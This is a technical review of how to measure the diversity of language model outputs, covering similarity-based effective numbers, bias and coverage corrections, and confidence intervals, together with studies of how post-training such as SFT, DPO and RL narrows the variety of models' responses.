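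Mean pairwise distance excludes self-comparisons, so 1/(1 − mean distance) gives the corrected effective number. For ten responses from each model, the correction raises the effective number from 2.86 to 3.60 for Model A and from 1.49 to 1.57 for Model B. The drop from A to B therefore increases from 48% to 56%.

The corrected number can exceed $n$, and it is noisy when diversity is high. For a model with ten equally common, completely dissimilar answers, samples of 16 would typically give estimates from about 8 to 14. If only one of the 120 pairs in a sample matched and the rest had zero similarity, the estimate would be 120.

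The same approach works at order 3 with sets of three separate draws, and at higher whole-number orders with larger sets. Order 1 has no equally simple correction. Miller's proposed estimator for it includes each response's similarity to itself. Excluding self-similarity tends to make the estimate too high instead, and makes it infinite if any response has a similarity of 0 to all the others.

### Responses that never appeared

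Ecologists have long tried to estimate how many species a survey missed, and the same methods work for meaning classes. They start from coverage, the total probability of the classes that appear in the sample. If coverage is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the next response will belong to a new class. Wright and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^{\,2}}{n\,\bigl(2f_2 + (n-1)f_1\bigr)}$$

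where $f_1$ is the number of classes that appear once and $f_2$ the number that appear twice. Many classes with a single member suggest that many more remain unseen.

Suppose 16 responses from a base model fall into nine classes, with 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 members, and 16 from its post-trained version fall into four, with 12, 2, 1 and 1. Their coverages are 0.70 and 0.88. The base model's sample is less complete even though the samples are the same size, so comparing them directly understates how much more diverse the base model is. Wright and colleagues therefore reduced every model's sample of claims on a topic to the lowest coverage that any model reached on it.

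This makes the comparison fairer, but the results depend on which models are included, because adding one very diverse model lowers the coverage used for all the others. The Google search results in that study had much lower coverage than the language models' outputs. Wright and colleagues reduced the search samples only if their coverage was above the minimum, so the figure for search is a lower bound.

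A different approach is to estimate the total number of classes. McCabe and colleagues derive the estimate $kn/(n-f_1)$ from the Good-Turing formula for coverage, where $k$ is the number of classes observed. This gives 13.1 classes for the base model above and 4.6 for the post-trained one, so the loss rises from 56% to 65%. The estimate equals $k$ if every observed class has at least two members, and it is undefined if every response has its own class. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimator. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) instead uses the estimated coverage to decide how to combine a Good-Turing estimate with one based on a graph of similarities between responses. Its gains are largest for the smallest samples.

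All these methods rely on accurate classes. If the sorting step fails to match two paraphrases, each may become its own class, which lowers the estimated coverage and makes the model appear to have more unseen ideas. The methods also need some classes with more than one member. If every response is its own item, as in the simplest use of the Leinster-Cobbold formula, then $f_1 = n$ and the estimated coverage is 0.

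Marcon, Zhang and Hérault (2014), in *The Decomposition of Similarity-Based Diversity and its Bias Correction*, extend coverage methods to the Leinster-Cobbold number. They have to guess how similar the unseen species are to the rest, so they use the average similarity between the observed species. One of their two estimators gives more weight to species that a survey could easily have missed, and the other estimates the contribution of unseen species directly.

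They tested both on a census of 20,852 trees from 229 species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, drawing 1,000 simulated samples at each size from 100 to 2,000 trees. The uncorrected number was the least accurate. The weighting method was more accurate at order 0.5, the direct method was very accurate at order 1.5, and the two almost agreed at order 1.2. But different species in this forest had an average similarity of only about 0.01, and the smallest samples were several times larger than most samples of responses to a prompt, so the results may not carry over to 16 responses with similarities around 0.7.

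The *div_similarity* function in the R package divent implements these corrections. It offers seven estimators, including the uncorrected one. According to its documentation, there is no method yet for converting similarity-based diversity to a different sample size, so researchers can't standardise coverage as they would for Hill numbers.

### How many samples the Vendi Score needs

The order-2 Vendi Score has the same bias as the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number, and the same correction works if one averages the squared similarities. The order-1 score is harder to estimate. Friedman and Dieng state that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, citing a theorem by Bach (2022). Ospanov and Farnia reply that this theorem may not guarantee convergence at the sample sizes people use, which are mostly below 10,000.

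Ospanov and Farnia prove their own bounds. At order 2, with a probability of at least 95%,

$$\left|\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat V_2}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{V_2}}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{118}{n}}$$

where $\hat V_2$ is the score of the sample and $V_2$ is the true value. This holds for any valid similarity function and any number of embedding dimensions. But both terms on the left lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is empty until $n$ exceeds 118, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 11,800 samples. Actual errors are usually much smaller, since the bound has to cover the worst case.

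At order 1, the bound also grows with the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 20,000 samples, it still allows an error of about 12.5 in the logarithm of the score, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

In Ospanov and Farnia's experiments on 400,000 GPT-4 paragraphs about 100 countries, the order-1 score converged quickly with cosine similarity but was still rising at 20,000 paragraphs with a bell-shaped similarity function. They suggest keeping only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and dividing the sum of the rest equally among them. This truncated score needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $t$, but it estimates a different quantity from the original score. None of these results supports using an order-1 Vendi Score from 16 or 50 responses to estimate the model's score, although it can still describe the sample.

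### Putting an interval around the number

The most common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of size $n$ from the original responses, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. This works badly for diversity because the new samples contain duplicates, and a response has a similarity of 1 to its own copy. A bootstrap sample drawn from 16 responses contains about 10.3 distinct responses on average. If the true diversity at order 2 is 10, the original sample gives about 6.4 and the bootstrap samples centre on about 4.8, so the whole interval could lie below the true value.

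The jackknife avoids duplicates by leaving out one response at a time. If $\theta_i$ is the estimate without response $i$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of these, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}$$

For Model B, the mean similarity between separate responses is 0.64, with a jackknife standard error of 0.16. An approximate 95% interval for the effective number runs from 1.05 to 3.2, so ten responses are too few to distinguish near-total collapse from moderate variety. The jackknife fails for Model A. Leaving out any one response still gives an effective number of 3.60, so the estimated standard error is 0, even though another ten responses would rarely split so evenly among five themes. This can happen whenever all the responses are equally ordinary, meaning that each has the same average similarity to the others.

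When a study has many prompts, it is better to calculate diversity for each prompt and then resample the prompts. A resample can include the same prompt twice, but it never compares a response with its own copy. Wright and colleagues did something similar with their 155 topics. To compare two models, one should first take the difference in diversity between them on each prompt, because some prompts allow more varied responses than others. The resulting confidence interval doesn't correct bias in the diversity estimates themselves.

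### Settings that must match

Measured diversity depends on how the software samples tokens. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both can considerably change the diversity of a single token choice.

| Setting | Probabilities of three tokens | Hill number of order 2 |
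|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.17 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 1.54 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.80 |

Researchers should therefore use the same settings for every model. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* describes sampling at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9 to match the study it re-examines, except where a provider required different settings. Wright and colleagues used the same values and capped responses at 2,100 tokens.

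The same sampling settings can affect a base model and its post-trained version differently. A top-p of 0.9 leaves at least one alternative if the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.85, but none if post-training raises that probability to 0.92. A small change in the model then removes all choice at that point. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p avoids this, although some base models then drift into nonsense, which would count as diversity under a similarity score. It seems best to report results with and without top-p, since most users never sample from the full set of tokens.

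Response length matters because a long response can contain several ideas. The 750 metaphors in the Hivemind re-examination compared time to 37 things. Of these, 26 appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists. Asking every model for exactly one answer, within the same word limit, would remove much of this difference between models.

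Prompt format is the hardest setting to match. An assistant's prompts normally have special markers around the user's message, while a base model may need a heading such as "Answer:" or a few examples before it responds. Those examples can narrow the base model's responses, but without them it may drift off topic and appear more diverse than it is. A researcher can give both models the same plain-text format, and also test the assistant in its usual format to see how much of the difference comes from the format alone.

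### One prompt at a time

Pooling responses to different prompts can completely hide a collapse. Ecologists have the same problem when they study several sites at once, so they distinguish alpha, beta and gamma diversity. Leinster describes alpha as the average diversity within the sites, beta as the variation between them, and gamma as the diversity of the whole region. Beta can also be expressed as an effective number of equally large, completely distinct sites.

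Suppose a region has two forests of the same size, and all species are wholly dissimilar and equally common within each forest.

| Species in the two forests | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten in both | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten in each, none shared | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| One in each, not shared | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the last case, the region has two species although each forest has only one. Similarly, a model that gave the same response every time it saw a given prompt would, across 100 unrelated prompts, have a gamma diversity of about 100 and an alpha diversity of 1. Alpha is the figure to report because collapse concerns repeated responses to the same prompt.

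*How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) defines all three quantities for any similarity matrix. Its alpha is the ordinary mean of the separate diversities at order 0, the geometric mean at order 1 and the harmonic mean at order 2. For two prompts with diversities of 10 and 2, these means are 6, 4.47 and 3.33. Taking the harmonic mean is equivalent to averaging the mean similarities and then taking the reciprocal, which is also how Jost avoids averaging effective numbers directly. Because the harmonic mean gives so much weight to the least diverse prompts, a study should also show how the results vary across prompts.

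Averaging the similarities first also reduces sampling costs, because the mean similarity between separate draws is unbiased even with two responses per prompt, and its random errors largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. For alpha at order 2, it is therefore often better to spend a fixed budget on more prompts than on more responses per prompt. Low orders and coverage estimates still need many responses per prompt.

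Reeve and colleagues also require that alpha and beta stay the same when a site is split into two identical halves. Their measures meet this requirement, but Jost's versions meet it only at order 1. At order 1, gamma also always equals alpha times beta. Reeve and colleagues do not expect this product rule to hold at other orders, and they consider it less important than being able to compare individual sites.

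The same framework can treat each model as a site and its responses to one prompt as the sample from that site. Alpha then describes repetition within a model, and gamma describes the diversity of all the models' responses pooled together. The two can rank topics differently. Among the twelve metaphor topics in the Hivemind re-examination, time was the least diverse within models but the third least diverse when responses were pooled.

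Uncorrected estimates can also make identical models appear different. Suppose two identical models each have a true diversity of 10 and each give 16 responses. The uncorrected order-2 estimate is 6.4 for each model but 7.8 for the pool of 32, so beta appears to be 1.22 when it should be 1. Removing the self-comparisons fixes this.

### When a pool is less diverse than its parts

As Reeve and colleagues define them, gamma is never lower than alpha with Hill numbers, but it can be when similarities are included, as in the earlier example of a model that always hedges. In another of their examples, there are two groups of three items, and similarity is 0.5 between items in the same group and 0.7 between items in different groups. Each group has a diversity of 1.5 at every order, but the pool has a diversity of 1.46, so beta is 0.98, fewer than one distinct group. Such a pattern could arise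 if similarity were the chance of passing on a disease that spreads only between men and women. For responses, it would mean that two models each avoid repeating themselves but closely resemble each other.

At order 2, this cannot happen if the similarity matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lists of shares in two collections, and let $c$ be their average, which describes an equal pool. Then

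$$c^{\top}Zc = \tfrac12\,a^{\top}Za + \tfrac12\,b^{\top}Zb - \tfrac14\,(a-b)^{\top}Z(a-b)$$

The left side is the mean similarity within the pool, and the first two terms on the right are the average of the mean similarities within the collections. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, the last product is at least zero, so pooling can't raise the mean similarity above that average. It can in the example because the matrix there has an eigenvalue of −0.1. The Vendi Score also requires a positive semidefinite matrix, and subtracting a baseline can violate that requirement.

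The condition is not enough at order 1. In Miller's 18-item counterexample, one central item has a similarity of 0.2 to each of 17 others, which have a similarity of 0.045 to one another. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it meets the condition. One collection contains only the central item. In a second, the central item has a 90% share and the other 17 divide the rest equally. Their order-1 entropies average 0.12053, but an equal pool of the two collections has an entropy of 0.12050. This drop is far too small to matter in practice. The drop in the hedge example is much larger, but its matrix does not meet the condition.

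According to Miller, pooling at order 1 is safe for any two items and for all-or-nothing meaning classes. Miller also proves that it is safe when similarity is $e^{-|s-t|}$, where $s$ and $t$ are the positions of two responses on a single numerical scale, such as how strongly each supports a policy. This proof does not cover embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

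## What the measures show in post-trained models

By 2024, Kirk and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries of the same text more alike. Their result left open which stage of training removes the most variety and how much of the lost variety was worth having. Karouzos and colleagues gave the most detailed answer so far in April 2026, when they published measurements of the Olmo 3 models. The average Vendi Score of 16 responses to a prompt fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 after post-training.

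### Thirteen Olmo models

All 13 models have about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 derive from it. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. The developers trained both lines with SFT, DPO and RL, and released a model after each stage. For the other six, called RL-Zero, they applied RL directly to the base model.

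Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, fiction and contested questions, mostly with about 500 prompts each. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and removed the Think models' reasoning to measure only the final answers. The developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, so people who follow that advice probably see more variety than these figures show.

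The mean pairwise distance between embeddings averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

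SFT reduced diversity more than any other stage in both lines, and the drop was much larger in Think. DPO then reduced it only slightly in Think, which had little diversity left, but considerably in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data, since Think learned from the outputs of two teacher models and Instruct from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. For example, Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning and include calls to software tools.

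The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and it recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that model had lost. The 38% fall in the table is therefore what remained of a larger one. If this result holds elsewhere, further training on broader examples can undo part of a collapse.

The same RL method slightly raised the distance in the Think line and lowered it in the Instruct line. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Instruct's RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's distance.

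The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity but were not much more accurate. On GSM8K they got between 50% and 61% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They seem to have kept their diversity partly because training changed them so little. The type of reward also mattered. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

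The base model's outputs were most varied on story prompts, where the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both lines. A language model judge rated the final models' stories better than the base model's 97% of the time. The post-trained model is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for one who wants sixteen.

Meanwhile, wording became more varied. On the story prompts, the length-adjusted count of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think and 0.79 for Instruct. Across all 15 tasks, it averaged 0.42 for the base model and 0.58 for both final models, although it fell on some tasks, including school maths. The base model's very low score for stories may partly reflect repetition within a story, which is a different fault from giving the same story twice. Still, someone who measured only wording would have concluded that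 post-training increased diversity.

The results for contested questions are harder to interpret. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, mean pairwise distance fell by 78% in Think. Karouzos and colleagues also used an entailment model to check whether pairs of responses agreed or contradicted each other. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, where a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. Think's responses were therefore much closer together in the embedding but still contradicted one another about as often as before. They may express several positions in similar language, or they may just be inconsistent, and these two possibilities can't be told apart from the score.

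### Three percentages for one collapse

The same 16 responses and embeddings show very different losses of diversity depending on the measure. Computed over distinct pairs of responses, the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number is $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean pairwise distance. Applying this formula to the averages reported by Karouzos and colleagues gives the last row of the table.

| Measure | Base | Think | Loss |
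|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.32 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Leinster-Cobbold number, order 2 | 1.47 | 1.14 | 23% |

The last row is calculated from averages, and Karouzos and colleagues did not report it. Averaging before converting to effective numbers does little harm here, since Reeve and colleagues define order-2 alpha diversity the same way. Converting each task separately and then averaging the effective numbers gives a similar loss, 25%.

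All three percentages are correct. They differ partly because the measures have different minimums. Mean distance can fall to 0, but an effective number can't fall below 1, because even a model that always repeats itself gives one answer. Subtracting 1 from the order-2 figures leaves 0.47 and 0.14, a loss of 71%.

The measured loss in effective number also depends on the similarity scale. Suppose the baseline similarity between different ideas is 0.5, and no cosine in the sample is lower. Subtracting this baseline and rescaling similarities to run from 0 to 1 doubles every distance. The two mean distances become 0.64 and 0.24, and the effective numbers become 2.78 and 1.32, a loss of 53%. With a baseline of 0.6, the effective numbers would be 5 and 1.43, a loss of 71%. The loss in mean distance stays at 62% in both cases because the rescaling multiplies both means by the same amount.

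Mean distance does not show how many different answers a model gives, but its percentage loss has the advantage of not depending on a baseline that nobody has measured for these tasks and this embedding. The two baselines above are only illustrations, and both would be too high for fiction, where the base model's stories have an average cosine similarity of 0.46.

The measures also disagree about which tasks suffered most. The table compares the base model with the final Think model.

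| Task | Loss in mean distance | Loss in Vendi Score | Loss in order-2 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 63% | 62% | 43% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 78% | 65% | 35% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70% | 38% | 13% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 54% | 9% | 20% |

On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the mean distance falls by more than half, while the Vendi Score falls only from 2.2 to 2.0. This may be because the base model's responses formed a few tight groups that were far apart. If 16 responses split into two groups of eight, identical within each group and with a cosine of 0.4 between groups, their mean distance is 0.32 and their Vendi Score is only 1.84. If all 16 are equally far apart, the same mean distance gives a Vendi Score of 4.15. The base model's figures, 0.319 and 2.2, are much closer to the first case. One group might consist of answers and the other of stray text,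 but that can't be confirmed from the averages.

A claim such as "post-training removes half of a model's diversity" therefore means little without the measure, the order and the similarity scale. Still, all three measures fall on all 15 tasks, so it would be wrong to conclude that the collapse is an artefact.

### Variety that comes from mistakes

A base model's outputs might look diverse only because it makes many mistakes, since there are usually more ways to get a sum wrong than right.

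Karouzos and colleagues tested whether post-training reduces diversity only by removing mistakes, in which case the correct answers would be as varied as before. On six tasks where software can check the answer, they calculated the mean pairwise distance among all responses to a prompt, and then among the correct ones only. They report that 83% of the fall in distance remained among correct answers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for the programming test MBPP, and under 10% for HumanEval, another programming test.

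The averages that Karouzos and colleagues report for each model imply higher shares than these, 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP. They may have averaged over prompts differently. The discrepancy matters most for MBPP, where it determines whether most of the loss is harmless.

The HumanEval result also rests on little data. By one of the paper's counts, the base model solved only 1.6% of these problems on the first attempt, which left few problems with the two correct programs needed for a comparison. These were presumably among the easiest. This could bias the result in either direction, because the base model's correct answers and the Think model's come largely from different problems.

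On school maths, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for Think's. About half of the base model's 16 answers were correct, while Think got about 15 right. The order-1 Vendi Score tends to grow with the number of responses, so the gap would probably be wider if both models had the same number of correct answers.

Some of this surviving variety is useful. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, but Think had less room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off, which each got about 49% of algebra problems right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

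Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning to test whether reasoning before answering makes the answers less diverse. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task, but their figures show that it did for summaries.

| Summaries of | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Preferred to a reference summary, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
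| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

For Reddit posts, the distance without reasoning is almost back to the base model's 0.353. But the judge rated these summaries much lower, so the extra variety may come largely from bad summaries. The conclusion holds better for the other tasks, where distance changed little.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among unacceptable outputs has little practical value. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with SFT, DPO or RL. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming prompts and ran them on test inputs. They counted a program as acceptable if it returned a result on every input without an error, and two programs as the same if all their results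 matched. For 100 story prompts, a language model rated both quality and similarity.

When Shypula and colleagues ignored quality, models trained with DPO or RL were less diverse than those that had only been through SFT. When they took quality into account, the same models were more diverse. There was still evidence of collapse among the acceptable programs, where models trained with DPO or RL produced more duplicates.

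Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model gives 16 responses after SFT, of which four are acceptable and all four differ. After preference tuning, 14 are acceptable and they fall into six kinds. The user now has six good options instead of four, even though the good responses repeat much more. The number of good options matters to someone who can easily filter the outputs, while the repetition matters to someone studying how training narrows a model.

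The score for programs is biased towards the optimistic reading because Shypula and colleagues count a working program and a broken one as completely different. If a model's working programs all did the same thing, and their share rose from 10% of the output to 50%, the score would rise from about 0.18 to 0.5 even though the model produced no new kind of working program. The score for stories avoids this by multiplying each distance by the quality of both stories, but it depends on one model's judgement throughout.

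### Other evidence on training stages and model size

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured an older model, OLMo 2, without embeddings. A separate base model reads ten responses to the same prompt one after another. If the responses are repetitive, the earlier ones help it to predict the last one. The score is

$$D = C \times a_{10}$$

where $a_{10}$ is how surprising the tenth response is, in bits per byte of text, after the other nine. $C$ measures how plausible the responses are individually, so that random characters do not count as diverse. Khoriaty and colleagues average the result over many orderings of the responses.

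When people wrote sets of responses to be either varied or repetitive, the score distinguished the two with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for an embedding method. It handles incoherent text poorly. In one test, scrambled responses scored higher (0.29) than coherent responses with several distinct ideas (0.19), the opposite of what the developers intended.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Everyday instructions | Prompts from *NoveltyBench* |
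|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RL | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score falls at every stage, for total losses of 42% and 37% on the two sets of prompts. SFT accounts for most of the drop on both. These percentages are not comparable with those for Olmo 3, because this score is measured in bits per byte and is not an effective number. Khoriaty and colleagues also used a different setup, sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p, capping each response at 100 tokens, and cutting the responses to a prompt to the same length. The base model received plain text and the others their usual chat format, so format may explain some of the first drop. Both studies found a large loss at SFT and smaller changes later.

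Larger models know more, so they might be expected to keep more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions at four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled every story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropies of the labels.

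Diversity rose with size among the base models and fell with size among the tuned ones, so the gap between the two was widest for the largest models. *NoveltyBench* had already found less variety in larger models, but it included no base models for comparison. Springer and colleagues also tried asking for several stories at once and having the model brainstorm first. These prompts increased diversity but did not close the gap. When asked for several stories, however, larger Llama models were no longer less diverse than smaller ones.

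The entropy of one-word labels ignores similarity, so "forest" and "woodland" would count as two different locations. But this flaw seems unlikely to explain the opposite trends in base and tuned models, because it would have to affect them quite differently.

How diversity changes with model size also depends on whether the measure counts only outputs of acceptable quality. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models had somewhat more diversity among their acceptable programs and stories than smaller models did. Per parameter, though, the small models produced more distinct working programs from a fixed number of samples. A researcher who needs many different programs on a small budget might do better with a small model.

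### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its data

Springer and colleagues found that the models that fitted their SFT data best were the least diverse, and that adding more SFT examples made the collapse worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found instead that more examples brought a model's diversity closer to the human level.

The study fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Its "base" models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study concerns repairing a collapse and can't show how post-training caused it. Its measure, called kernel effective diversity in the paper, is one divided by the expected similarity of two independent responses. This is exactly the Leinster-Cobbold number of order 2.

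The first test used answers to three large opinion surveys. Skobelev and colleagues described a demographic group to the model, asked it a survey question, and compared the spread of its answers with that of answers from real people in the group. They treated different answers as wholly dissimilar, so the measure was an ordinary Hill number. Before fine-tuning, the effective number of answers from three of the four models was between about one-third and two-thirds of the human number on a typical question. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level.

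After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. However, fine-tuning on small amounts of data could reduce diversity. Early in fine-tuning on the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's effective number fell to less than half its original value before recovering.

The second test used graded similarity. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of up to 2,647 problems, and the researchers compared programs by counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than those written by people, while programs from both Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models towards the human level. The comparisons exclude programs with invalid syntax but include those that fail to solve the problem, so mistakes could explain some of Qwen's extra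 variety.

Both sets of results make sense if SFT moves a model's output diversity towards that of its training examples. Thousands of survey answers from different people contain a lot of disagreement, whereas instruction data tends to contain one approved style of answer. The Olmo results fit this too, since the line with two teachers lost the most diversity at SFT and broader data restored some of it.

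Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this claim. If $D_{\text{model}}$ and $D_{\text{target}}$ are the order-2 numbers of the model and of the population that its examples come from, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{D_{\text{model}}}-\frac{1}{D_{\text{target}}}\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the population's responses. It is 0 for a perfect match. For a population with an effective number of 2 and a KL of 0.01, the model's effective number must lie between 1.67 and 2.5.

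The bound is much more useful for survey answers, which are a single choice, than for essays, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 per token over 300 tokens gives a KL divergence of 3, which makes the bound uninformative because two average similarities can never differ by more than 1.

DPO and RL work differently, and more data may not help with them. Both commonly train toward a model that multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose ten wholly dissimilar responses are equally likely, and one earns a reward 0.5 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, that response becomes $e^5$, or 148, times as likely as each of the others and takes 94% of the probability. The effective number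 of order 2 falls from 10 to 1.12. A small difference in reward can therefore cause a near-total collapse even if training reaches its target exactly. Olmo 3's RL stage did not penalize moving away from the starting point, so this calculation does not apply to it directly.

Springer and colleagues propose a remedy that separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During the original training, each document comes with a short list of tags, such as its topic and setting. During SFT, the model learns to write good responses that match given tags, but SFT does not adjust how it chooses the tags. When someone asks for a story, the model picks tags with the variety it learned from the original documents, then writes a story to fit them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and the tuned one.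 Because the original training must include the tags, developers can't easily apply the method to a model they have already trained.

### Newer models and rare outputs

Evidence on whether newer models are more diverse is mixed and mostly indirect. Wright and colleagues found that newer models usually covered a topic with more distinct claims, but they tested no base models. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* found no steady improvement in diversity among image models. The researchers asked OpenAI's image models for a picture of Vienna 30 times each and recorded the main landmark. GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's Cathedral in 97% of its pictures and was the least diverse model at every order, below both older DALL·E models.

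That study calculates both Hill numbers and Leinster-Cobbold numbers for the same outputs. It based the similarity of two landmarks on how closely Wikidata, a public database, connects them, so two churches were more alike than a church and an opera house. DALL·E 2, the oldest model, had the highest Hill number above order 1, but GPT Image 1.5, the newest, had the highest Leinster-Cobbold number above about order 1.5. Thirty pictures of one city are a small sample, and DALL·E 2 produced no recognisable landmark in a third of its attempts. Still, the result confirms that including similarity can change which model looks most diverse, as it did with the butterflies.

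A model with a low effective number may still be able to produce more varied output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and subjects, but the large sample also included novel poems, and for unusual requests the models' variety approached that of human poets. The authors prefer to call the problem laziness because the models can write differently but rarely do.

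Such a model has high diversity at order 0 and low diversity at order 2. The order-0 value may be more relevant to a researcher who can draw a million samples, but the order-2 value describes what someone who asks for one poem, or even sixteen, will see. Studies of post-training have generally reported a single number for each measure, which can't show both values.

No published study appears to apply the Leinster-Cobbold formula, under that name, to a base language model and its post-trained version. Skobelev and colleagues come closest, but they use only order 2 and start from already post-trained models. Khoriaty and colleagues have publicly released much of the data for such a study, with ten responses to each of 300 prompts from all four stages of OLMo 2. A researcher could use these responses to calculate corrected effective numbers at order 2, and test them against several baselines,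 without sampling new text.
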